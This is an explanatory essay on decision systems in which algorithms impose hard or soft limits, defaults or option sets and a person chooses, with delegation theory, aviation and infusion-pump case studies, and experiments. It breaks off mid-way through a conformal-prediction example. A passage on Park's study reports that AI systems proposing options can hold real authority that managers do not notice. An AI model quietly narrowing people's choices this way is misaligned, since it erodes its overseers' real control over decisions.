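# Human-AI decision systems in which an algorithm sets guardrails and a person makes the final choice

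## How an algorithm can limit a choice that a person makes

In some decision systems, an algorithm rules out certain options or makes them harder to take, and a person chooses among the rest. These restrictions are called guardrails, or limits, and the range of options they leave open is the person's discretion. Hospitals, courts, police forces and insurers use versions of this arrangement. The hope is that the algorithm will catch the person's predictable mistakes while the person supplies knowledge that the algorithm lacks. In other systems, people set the limits and software chooses within them.

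### Five kinds of limit

The child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to give each report of child maltreatment a risk score. According to *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024), a report goes forward automatically if its score exceeds certain thresholds; otherwise, a social worker sees the score along with other information and decides. Suppose the social worker had four options: a visit today, a visit within the week, a referral to a family support service, or closing the report. An algorithm could shape that choice in at least five ways.

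- A hard limit is one that the social worker cannot cross. Above a certain score, the form has no button for closing the report.
- A soft limit gives way to effort. The social worker can still close a high-scoring report, but only after a warning and with a written reason.
- An option set is a shortened list. The screen shows only the two kinds of visit, and the social worker picks one. (Statisticians can build such a list so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability, and then call it a prediction set.)
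- A default takes effect unless the social worker changes it. The form arrives with "visit within the week" already filled in.
- A one-way override lets the social worker depart from the algorithm's setting in one direction only, for instance towards a faster response and never towards a slower one.

An override is a person's decision to depart from what the algorithm set or recommended. The kinds of limit overlap. An option set that the person cannot leave is a hard limit in the form of a list. The actual Allegheny rule, as Xu describes it, works like a one-way override across the whole caseload, because social workers can add investigations to those the score triggers but cannot remove any. If there are only two options, an algorithm that removes one with a hard limit has in effect decided the case.

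Plain advice differs from all of these because it leaves every response open and equally easy to take, as when the social worker merely sees a score. Routing also differs because it sends some cases to the machine and others to the person, and whichever gets a case decides it alone. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of hybrid systems by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), treats routing as a separate family of designs, in which an "orchestrator" assigns each case. The person can also assign the cases. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models people who hand cases to a machine when the two observe different features of each case. The designer must then choose which categories of case the machine should perform well on.

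Approval is the arrangement most similar to a limit. In the survey's running example, a dermatologist sees a picture of a skin lesion with the machine's diagnosis, and accepts or rejects the diagnosis. Unlike a default, which takes effect if the person does nothing, a proposal doesn't take effect until the person accepts it.

Four more terms recur in this field. Private information is information about a case that the person has and the algorithm lacks, such as a neighbour's tone of voice on the telephone. Complementarity means that the person and the algorithm do better together than either would alone. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A nominal choice is a final decision that a person formally makes but could not in practice make differently.

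### Why limit someone who knows more

Restricting a social worker's choice can seem odd when the social worker knows things that the score leaves out. That knowledge seems like a reason to let the social worker decide, while poor judgement would seem like a reason not to ask for the social worker's view at all.

Economists have studied how to limit another person's choices since Bengt Holmström posed the question in 1977 and again in 1984. In his model, a principal (such as an agency) wants a good decision, and an agent (such as an employee) knows the circumstances but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent according to the decision the agent makes, but can fix in advance the set of actions from which the agent may choose. A wider set makes more use of the agent's knowledge but also gives the agent more room to pursue other aims. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso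 and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best set is an interval (everything between a floor and a ceiling) and shows that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. Economists use this result to explain why managers face spending caps, why regulators impose price ceilings and why trade agreements specify maximum tariffs (Kleiner, 2022, *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*).

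None of this work needs an algorithm, but an algorithm can set a different ceiling for each case, which a spending cap cannot easily do.

### A worked example

Suppose an action is a number, such as a dose or a budget, and the right action in a given case is x + z. The algorithm can compute x from its data. The person knows both x and z. The private information is z, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The person always aims 0.2 too high. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so an error of 0.4 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.2.

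If the algorithm acts alone, its best choice is x. Its error is then z, and the average of z² over the range is 1/12, or 0.083. The unrestricted person makes an error of 0.2 every time, for a loss of 0.040. The person therefore does better than the algorithm, and a ceiling helps only if it brings the average loss below 0.040.

Write the ceiling as x + c. The person wants x + z + 0.2, so the ceiling binds whenever z exceeds c − 0.2. In all of those cases the action is the same, namely x + c. When one action has to serve a whole group of cases, the one with the smallest average squared error is the average of the right actions in the group. Here z runs evenly from c − 0.2 up to 0.5, so its average is (c + 0.3)/2. Setting c equal to that average gives c = 0.3. (The edge of the group moves as c moves, but a case right on the edge gets the same action either way, so this does not disturb the answer.)

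Under a ceiling of x + 0.3, the person chooses freely in 60% of cases, with a loss (squared error) of 0.040 in each. In the other 40%, the action equals the ceiling. The error in those cases ranges from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low, and the average loss is 0.013. The overall average loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013 = 0.029. This is an example of complementarity, because the person with a ceiling has a lower average loss than either the algorithm alone (0.083) or the person without a ceiling (0.040).

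The same steps work for any bias b up to 0.5. The best ceiling is x + 0.5 − b, and the average loss under it is b² − (4/3)b³.

| Person's bias | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Best ceiling | Person under that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | x + 0.4 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | x + 0.3 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | x + 0.2 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | x + 0.1 | 0.075 |
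| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | x | 0.083 |

A person with a bias of 0.3 does worse alone than the algorithm does alone. An organisation that compared the two and kept only the better one would drop the person, and would miss the table's largest improvement over the better of the two. The person and the algorithm together have a loss of 0.054, against 0.083 for the algorithm alone.

At a bias of 0.5 the benefit disappears. Even when z is at its lowest, −0.5, the person wants x or more, so a ceiling at x binds in every case and the person's choice carries no information. At this bias or any larger one, the best rule is to use x without asking the person. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates a matching result from Holmström. There, the right action lies between 0 and 1, and the permitted interval runs from b to 1 − b, where b is the bias. The interval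 shrinks to the single action 1/2 once the bias reaches one half. Shifting that scale down by one half gives the example above. The floor at b has no effect, because the person never wants less than b. The interval widens as the bias falls, a pattern political scientists call the Ally Principle because allies get more discretion.

A ceiling sometimes rules out a higher action that both the designer and the person would prefer. In the example with a bias of 0.2, this happens whenever z is above 0.3, which is a fifth of all cases. Kleiner explains that the designer should keep the ceiling anyway, because the person would choose the higher actions too often if they were allowed. That is correct on average, but the person decides one case at a time, and in each of these cases is right to say that the ceiling is too low.

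Kleiner also shows that limiting several decisions together can avoid the collapse at high bias. Suppose two cases have independent values of z, and the person can divide the algorithm's total between the two actions but can't change it. If the person aims too high by the same amount in both cases, this bias doesn't affect the division, because raising one action lowers the other. The person can still use their knowledge of which case needs more. With the numbers above, the loss per case falls from 0.083 to 0.042, however large the common bias is. Fixing the total across cases can therefore preserve judgement that a separate ceiling on each case would eliminate.

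### When a ceiling is the wrong shape

The interval result depends on z being spread evenly. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a counterexample in which permitting two separate actions works better than permitting a range. The right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the person aims 0.1 too high. If the rule permits only those two actions, the person chooses 0.4 when they want 0.5 and 0.9 when they want 1.0, so the choice is always right. The best ceiling, 0.9, lets the person choose 0.5 when 0.4 is right, for an average loss of 0.005.

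Anesi and Seidmann find the same pattern whenever there are only a few distinct situations, and use juries as an example. Jurors who lean towards reaching some verdict may convict on a lesser charge as a compromise when the evidence on the serious charge is unclear. A judge can rule out this compromise by telling them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. The Ally Principle also weakens in their model, because a slightly larger bias usually shifts the whole permitted set upwards instead of shrinking it.

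Xu models decisions that have no middle option, where the designer can only decide or hand the decision over. Suppose the agency wants an investigation when the probability of harm is above 20%, but the social worker, who finds investigations costly, wants one only above 40%. The algorithm scores a case at 30%. If the social worker's own information will move that estimate to either 10% or 60%, the two will agree either way, so the agency should hand the case over. If it will only move the estimate to 25% or 35%, the agency would always investigate and the social worker never would, so the agency should decide. Xu proves that, in general, handing over is strictly better exactly when the principal (here, the agency) would make the same decision as the agent (the social worker) after seeing the agent's information.

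The condition gives a rationale for a rule like Allegheny's. When the score is very high, nothing the social worker is likely to know will bring the estimate below 20%, so there is little to gain by asking them. Xu also concludes from the condition that a policy of always keeping a person in the loop can make decisions strictly worse for some of the people affected than a fully automated system would.

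### What the example takes for granted

The designer in the worked example knows the person's bias exactly. If the ceiling stays at x + 0.3 but the person aims 0.4 too high, the average loss is 0.088, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If the person has no bias, the same ceiling only increases the average loss, from zero under free choice to 0.003. If the person aims 0.2 too low, the ceiling never takes effect, and the person needs a floor instead.

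The person is also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. If the person's aim varied randomly from case to case, with a standard deviation of about 0.21 on top of the bias, free choice would lose as much as the algorithm does. A ceiling reduces the high errors that such noise produces, but not the low ones.

The benefit of a limit also depends on how accurately the algorithm calculates x. If x is 0.2 too low, the ceiling is also 0.2 too low, and the average loss rises to 0.040, the same as with no limit. A larger error in that direction makes the limit worse than none. If x is 0.2 too high, the gain from the limit is halved. The person knows the right action and can see the mistake, but cannot correct it under a hard limit.

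The example assumes that the designer's aim is right, so it counts every difference between the person and the designer as the person's error. A social worker who investigates less than the agency wants may be avoiding work, as in Xu's illustration, or may be giving more weight to the harm that an investigation does to a family. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide whose aim is correct before computing any ceiling.

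Finally, the example assumes that z never leaves its range. Suppose that an emergency that nobody planned for occasionally raises it to 1.0. The ceiling of x + 0.3 is then 0.7 too low, and the loss is 0.49, compared with the usual 0.04 for a person who chooses freely. This seems to be the best case for a soft limit. Within the original range a soft limit adds nothing, because even at z = 0.5 a person who crosses the ceiling overshoots by as much as the ceiling undershoots. Far outside the range, crossing is worth enough that a person will put up with some paperwork to do it. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, study this kind of device, where the principal attaches wasteful activities such as bureaucratic paperwork to certain actions. They find that the best possible rule can include such activities, even though the principal ultimately bears some of the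 burden.

### A designer with no idea which cases will come

Setting the ceiling at x + 0.3 also required knowing how often each value of z occurs, which a designer in a new field may not know. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for a designer who knows only that the right action lies between 0 and 1 and who wants to minimize the worst-case loss.

With a fixed rule, the answer is all or nothing. If the bias is at most one half, no rule has a better worst case than full freedom, and if it is larger, the designer should fix the action at 1/2. The reason is that any rule that responds to the person's information will somewhere let the person have exactly what he or she wants, and there the designer suffers the full bias. (The ceiling in the worked example has this property. It lowers the average loss and leaves the worst case at 0.04.)

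The designer can do better by drawing the rule at random. The optimal version always permits one low action, called the default although nobody has filled it in beforehand. It always forbids a band of actions just above the default, and usually permits an interval of higher actions whose floor and ceiling vary from draw to draw. In low cases, the person stays at the default because the next permitted action is too high to be attractive. In higher cases, the person is willing to skip the forbidden band and then has some freedom to choose within the permitted interval.

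For a bias b, the default is b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)), and the worst-case loss is the square of the default. With a bias of 0.5, the default is 0.41, nothing between 0.41 and 0.59 is ever available, and the worst-case loss drops from 0.25 to 0.17. With a bias of 0.2, the loss drops only from 0.0400 to 0.0393, so the randomised rule matters mainly for people whose aims differ a lot from the designer's. The rule remains optimal when the designer knows only an upper bound on the bias, as He and colleagues show.

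In Jia's model, the designer knows a little more, namely the average case but not the spread, and the best rule becomes a ceiling drawn at random, with no gap. Jia concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. In a court or a benefits office, they could also give two people with identical files different limits, which seems hard to defend to the person with the stricter limit.

### Formal and real authority

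The person may not actually make the choice that the limit leaves to them, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can have formal authority while a subordinate has real authority.

In this model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one. The boss also investigates, which takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers; otherwise, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly could easily be worse and the two want roughly similar things. Suppose she forms her own view in one case out of ten, and the subordinate has a proposal ready in nine out of ten. The subordinate's proposal then settles 81% of cases, although the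 boss could have reversed every one. She decides even fewer cases herself when she has too many decisions to make or too little time for each.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but their argument applies wherever a proposer has information that the approver lacks. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies it to commercial AI systems and argues that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even when managers keep the formal sign-off. Some of that authority lies with the vendor. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after Meta trained it towards chosen values, and found that the later version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances of a decision changed. A manager who picks from such a system's suggestions chooses within limits that the vendor set, possibly without knowing they exist.

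A person's choice is nominal when they have formal authority over a decision but no real authority. This is hard to detect from the outside. An approver who agrees with the system 95% of the time may be checking carefully and finding it right, may have no time to check and sensibly defer, or may show automation bias, where they could check but do not. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence, such as what the approver does when the system is wrong.

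The distinction also matters for the worked example, which assumes that the person knows z without any effort. In practice, somebody has to make the telephone call or read the file. Aghion and Tirole show that an agent whom the principal cannot overrule has more reason to gather information, because it will affect the decision. The shape of a limit can also encourage an agent to gather information. Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent who must first decide whether to become informed, and find that removing some middle options can motivate the agent to do so by making it less attractive to stay uninformed and choose something safe. A ceiling so low that it binds in nearly every case gives the person almost no reason to find out z. If a designer then finds that the person adds very little and lowers the ceiling further, the designer may be reacting to an effect of the ceiling itself.

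## Aircraft and infusion pumps: limits that can and cannot be overridden

Airliners and hospital drug pumps have had hard and soft limits for decades. Engineers, pharmacists and nurses wrote the rules by hand, and the rules are simple compared with modern AI. But they restrict skilled people whose mistakes can kill, and accident investigators have reconstructed several failures almost second by second. The worked example with the ceiling of x + 0.3 assumed that the person has time to think and that the algorithm's errors stay modest, but neither assumption is safe in flight.

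### How an airliner blocks a command

On older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. On the Airbus A320, which US regulators approved in 1988, the pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers read the movement and send electrical signals to the machinery that moves most of the surfaces. Engineers call this fly-by-wire, and it lets the computers pass on less than the pilot asked for. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it flies safely, and flight envelope protection is the software that keeps it there. Airbus' *Safety beyond standard* (2023) compares this protection to the anti-lock brakes on a car.

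The best-documented protection concerns the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Increasing the angle produces more lift until the air stops following the wing. Lift then falls and the aircraft stalls. Small vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure the angle.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described in 2010 how the A320's computers use the angle of attack. Below a threshold angle, the sidestick works normally. Above it, each sidestick position corresponds to a particular angle of attack, and pulling all the way back corresponds to the highest angle the software allows. The pilot therefore cannot stall the aircraft while this mode is working. If the pilot lets go of the sidestick, the angle drops back to the threshold and stays there.

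The computers also prevent the pilot from banking (rolling to one side) beyond 67 degrees. They limit the load factor (the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight) to 2.5 when the flaps are retracted. If the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, they raise the nose to slow it down.

All of this applies in what Airbus calls normal law. The computers switch to alternate law or direct law when too many sensors, computers or hydraulic systems have failed. Alternate law originally had no protection in pitch (the raising and lowering of the nose), according to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*. It has no bank limit either, so a pilot can lose that hard limit during a flight. A newer spoken alert warns "bank, bank" above 45 degrees instead.

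### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

Airbus argues for hard limits partly because they let pilots react faster. A pilot who suddenly has to avoid a mountain can pull the sidestick all the way back and get nearly the maximum climb the wing can produce, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Airbus also argues that crews sometimes lose track of what the aircraft is doing and make the wrong input, and that the protections then act as a last barrier. The company says that aircraft with envelope protection have 90% fewer loss-of-control incidents than the generation before them. That is the manufacturer's own figure, and some of the drop probably has other causes because the two generations differ in more than their protections, but those other differences would need a large effect to explain most of it.

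Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, use soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it. Boeing gives the pilot final authority because a designer cannot foresee every emergency in which exceeding a limit is safer than staying within it. The same argument favours soft limits in other systems when an unplanned emergency calls for an action far outside the usual range.

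People usually cite China Airlines flight 006 in support of Boeing's side. In February 1985, one of the four engines on a Boeing 747 lost thrust. The autopilot could not hold the aircraft level against the uneven thrust and falling speed. The captain disconnected it, failed to make the right corrections, and lost control. He recovered stable flight at 9,500 feet, according to the NTSB report. The aircraft had major structural damage, but only two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries. Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists peak vertical forces of 4.8 and 5.1 times normal gravity during the descent, about double the 2.5 that an Airbus-style hard limit would have allowed.

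The record doesn't show that a hard limit would have killed everyone. The higher peak came as the aircraft passed 19,083 feet, more than 9,500 feet above the height at which the captain regained control, and a gentler pull might have been enough. Those forces are also hard to count as part of a clean recovery, because the aircraft was still out of control for much of the time. A bank limit might also have stopped the roll that began the dive. The case is decent evidence that a wing can survive more than its design limit, which a designer of hard limits should know, but it is weak evidence that the captain needed the extra force.

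The aviation industry has not chosen between the two designs. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a completed safety measure, calls for manufacturers to build protection against low speed, steep banks and uneven thrust into new aircraft, and allows "hard or soft limits".

### A hard limit during a ditching

On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, struck a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Just before touchdown he tried to flare, which means raising the nose to soften the impact. He held the sidestick fully back for the last 50 feet, but the nose rose less than he commanded.

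The NTSB found that at 150 feet the aircraft had slowed enough to enter the protected mode. That mode includes extra features that can weaken a nose-up command before the aircraft reaches the maximum angle of attack. At touchdown the angle was between 13 and 14 degrees, against a maximum of 17.5, so the software prevented the aircraft from using about 3.5 degrees that the stall limit would have allowed. Airbus's training material did not mention that this could happen.

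Even so, the NTSB did not recommend letting pilots override the limit. It recommended telling them about the weakened response. The investigators noted that the protection let the captain pull all the way back without risking a stall, and a stall at 50 feet without engine power would have been far worse than a hard landing. It is also unclear how much softer the landing could have been. In daylight simulator tests, pilots who knew what was coming met Airbus's target conditions for touching down on water once in 12 attempts.

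A soft safeguard failed on the same flight. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but the software silences it whenever a ground-proximity warning is sounding. Ground-proximity warnings sounded 15 times in the last 300 feet, so the low-speed warning never came on. It might have prompted the captain to keep more speed for the flare. The speed display showed that the aircraft was slow, but he had little attention for it.

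### When the sensors are wrong

Unlike the limits in the Hudson ditching, the computers on Qantas flight 72 had inaccurate data. On October 7, 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that supply air and motion data began to send brief false readings. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, describes how false angle-of-attack readings led the flight computers to push the nose down two minutes later. The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone without a seatbelt against the ceiling. A milder dive followed almost three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

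Having three units should protect against the failure of one. The software discarded a single false spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike could get through if it arrived just as this interval ended. ATSB (2011) called this a limitation of the algorithm, and Airbus redesigned it so that bad data from one unit could no longer have this effect. Nobody established why the unit failed.

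According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, the bad data also set off false stall and overspeed warnings. These warnings call for opposite responses, so at least one had to be wrong, and the crew had to work out which while flying the aircraft. An override might have shortened the dives, but a pilot probably could not have used one in time to prevent the first, because the command lasted less than two seconds.

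However, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011). If Airbus's figure for prevented loss of control is even roughly right, the hard limits have saved many more people than this fault hurt.

To enforce a limit on the angle of attack, the computers sometimes have to lower the nose themselves, so a false reading can cause a dive the pilot did not command. The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX had the same weakness, although it issued its own nose-down commands rather than limiting the pilot's. It did this when a single sensor showed a high angle of attack, and it repeated the commands after the pilots had countered them. False readings triggered it before the crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

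Air France flight 447 shows the opposite danger, in which the limits disappear because the computers reject the data. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an A330 over the Atlantic. As designed, the system rejected the inconsistent speeds, disconnected the autopilot and dropped to alternate law, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains. One of the two copilots noticed within seconds that they had lost the speeds and the normal protections. The other had already begun to raise the nose, which kept rising. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators on "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

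In normal law those inputs could not have caused a stall. The pilots lost this protection when they were most likely to need it, because the blocked tubes that disabled it also confused them. They still had a stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. But the warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, even though the aircraft was still stalled, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus has since offered software that keeps the warning active at any speed.

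### A recall of software meant to extend the limits

Airbus's later designs are meant to avoid such an abrupt loss of protection. In one change, the aircraft estimates its airspeed from its angle of attack, load factor and weight, so the autopilot can keep working when the speed sensors fail. Another change caps the nose-up angle in alternate law. The cap varies with altitude and, according to Airbus, would delay a potential stall if a pilot keeps pulling back. It is cruder than the limit in normal law, but it remains available after failures that disable that limit.

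The cap reached the A320 in L104, a software version for the computers that control the elevators (which raise and lower the nose) and ailerons (which roll the aircraft). Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) says the version was meant to reduce loss of control by keeping protections available after more kinds of failure. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 with one of these computers pitched down while cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The NTSB's preliminary report on *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) states that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within about five seconds.

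Airbus (2025) said on November 28 that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the European regulator ordered airlines to replace software version L104 with the earlier version before the next flight. The order temporarily grounded about half of the world's A320-family aircraft. EASA's updated order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), still describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. It warns that, in the worst case, such a movement could overstress the aircraft's structure.

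The recall is relevant to the case for hard limits, though less directly than the Qantas accident. EASA says that a software update introduced the weakness, and the same update extended the protections. That doesn't show that the new limits themselves caused the dive. But adding any protection means changing software that can move the elevators, and a designer should weigh the risk of that change against the accidents the protection is meant to prevent. After the recall, Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) listed the pitch cap on 20% of A320s and on no A330s, the type that Air France lost in 2009.

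### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, described errors that each took only one wrong entry or button press. In one case, someone set a newborn's pump to 304 millilitres an hour instead of 3.4. In another, someone entered a dose of nitroglycerin, a heart drug, as micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of micrograms per minute, and the patient received 60 times the intended amount.

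"Smart" pumps contain a drug library, a list of drugs with the usual strengths and dose limits for each. Hospitals generally write their own libraries, often with different limits for different wards. The nurse picks the drug from the list and enters the dose. If the dose crosses a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the dose or change it. If it crosses a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a lower dose. On many pumps the nurse can also skip the library and type in a rate, and then neither limit applies.

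In *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps* (2005), Rothschild and colleagues followed 744 heart surgery patients, alternating periods with the software's library and warnings on and off. There were 2.03 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the software off and 2.41 with it on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. While the software was on, nurses bypassed the library in about a quarter of infusions. Many nurses had little practice with the new pumps, and warnings came so often that staff stopped taking them seriously.

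The trial is better evidence of how the pumps worked as nurses used them than of what the limits could do if nobody bypassed them. Larsen, Parker and colleagues (2005), in *Standard drug concentrations and smart-pump technology*, found a more favourable result the same year. Reported errors at a children's hospital fell by 73% after it introduced smart pumps. However, the hospital also standardised its drug concentrations in the same period, so the limits may account for only part of the drop. Staff reports also miss errors that nobody notices.

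Better compliance would not have prevented every error, because a smart pump has the number the nurse typed but little information about the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that a pump cannot detect that a bag contains the wrong drug or hangs beside the wrong patient. It also cites a study by Nuckols and colleagues, who examined the records of 4,604 intensive care patients at two hospitals before and after the hospitals bought smart pumps. Of 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs, only four involved the kind of mistake the pumps could catch. Many of the others happened because staff failed to monitor the patient or to act when problems appeared.

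### Why people ignore warnings that are mostly false

Suppose nurses program 10,000 infusions, of which 10 contain a dangerous typing mistake. A soft limit catches all 10 but also flags 490 unusual doses that a doctor intended. A nurse who overrides every warning will be right 98% of the time. If each check takes a minute, the ward spends 50 minutes for every mistake it finds. That might be worthwhile for the hospital, but almost every warning a nurse sees is a false alarm, and after some weeks it is natural to press "confirm" without reading.

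For this reason, a high override rate doesn't by itself show that nurses are careless. In the example, the ideal rate is 98%. The figure to look for is how often they override the 10 warnings that are right, and a hospital can learn that only by checking what the doctor ordered. Rothschild's figure of a quarter is different again, since it counts infusions in which the nurse skipped the library and no warning could appear at all. (Doctors who receive warnings from language models face the same arithmetic.)

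Raising the soft limit would reduce the false warnings but let some moderate overdoses through without a warning. Many mistakes are larger, though. A rate of 304 instead of 3.4 is almost 90 times too high, and few if any doctors would order it for a newborn. A hospital can therefore set a hard limit far above any plausible dose and keep a soft limit for unusual doses that are sometimes correct.

### When a limit should yield

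We can compare hard and soft limits by the average harm per attempt to cross them. Let p be the share of attempts that are mistakes, H the harm from a mistake that goes through, and C the harm from blocking a correct attempt. Suppose a soft limit gets people to correct a fraction q of their mistakes and never deters them when they are right. The average harm per attempt is then p(1 − q)H under the soft limit and (1 − p)C under the hard one.

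In the nursing example, p is 2%, so if nurses correct half of the mistakes that the pump flags, the hard limit is better only when H is more than 98 times C. At a much higher dose, where perhaps 90% of attempts are mistakes, the hard limit is better unless blocking a correct dose does at least 4.5 times as much harm as letting a mistake through. If a ward ignores its warnings, q is close to zero, which somewhat strengthens the case for a hard limit. But a hard limit only helps if nurses can't skip the library, because one that is easy to bypass gives less protection than a soft limit whose warnings people read.

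A fast-developing danger also lowers q, because a warning is of little use without time to think about it. This is the strongest argument for Airbus's design. But speed also raises C. A nurse whose correct but unusual dose is blocked can telephone the pharmacy, and the patient usually loses only a few minutes, while a pilot near the ground has no similar option. So when both costs are high, the decision depends mostly on p, which depends on the sensors. Nearly every attempt to exceed the maximum angle of attack is a mistake when the data are good, but a false reading can make the limit bind even when the pilot is flying normally.

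That makes it reasonable for a limit to yield when its inputs disagree, as Airbus's does, as long as some protection remains. On flight 447, a limit the crew could not cross was replaced by a warning, which they did not act on. The pitch cap in alternate law is an attempt at something in between. It would not make p, q or C any easier to measure, and Airbus cannot run a randomized trial in which pilots lose their speed readings in flight. A hospital can count its warnings every week, but for rare emergencies the designer has to guess these numbers from simulators and a handful of accidents.

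## Experiments in which AI shortens the list of options

Laboratory experiments can measure how a guardrail affects people's decisions, which designers of aircraft and infusion pumps often have to guess. The experimenter knows the right answer to every task and can compare how people do alone, with an algorithm's advice, and with a shortened list of options. Most experiments so far have tested advice, with disappointing results, so a few researchers tried shortening the list instead.

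### Advice helps people but usually doesn't beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare very different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

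That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

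Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options, the kind a guardrail usually governs. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing, although the gain could be due to chance. Face matching, where people judge whether two photographs show the same person, follows the general pattern. In the earlier studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, people with AI never beat the AI alone.

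The design of the experiments may explain part of this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. The typical study gave people 30 tasks in one session without practice, which left them little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. With feedback, combinations did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (by 0.12), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies that also showed participants the AI's explanations (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them might explain the gap.

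Feedback seems worth trying, but in many jobs it isn't available. A social worker who closes a report of maltreatment, for example, may never find out whether the child was safe.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in most of the experiments both the person and the AI made a complete decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. The researchers suggest still combining people and AI, but giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. An option set is one way to divide a single decision. The AI discards the options it rates as implausible, and the person picks from the rest without having to work out when to trust the AI.

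### How to build a list with a known error rate

Suppose a wildlife agency has photographs from automatic cameras, each showing a fox, a dog, a coyote or a wolf. For each photograph, a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) gives every label a number between 0 and 1, and the four numbers add up to 1. These numbers may not be reliable probabilities, since labels given 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses the numbers to build a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, even if the numbers are badly off.

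For a frequency of 90%, the agency would proceed as follows.

1. Collect some photographs that the classifier did not train on and whose animals an expert has already identified. These are the calibration data. Suppose there are 19.
2. Give each photograph a score, which is 1 minus the classifier's number for the right label. A high score means that the classifier thought the right label unlikely.
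3. Sort the scores and take the 18th lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For each new photograph, list every label whose score is at most 0.75, which means every label with a number of at least 0.25.

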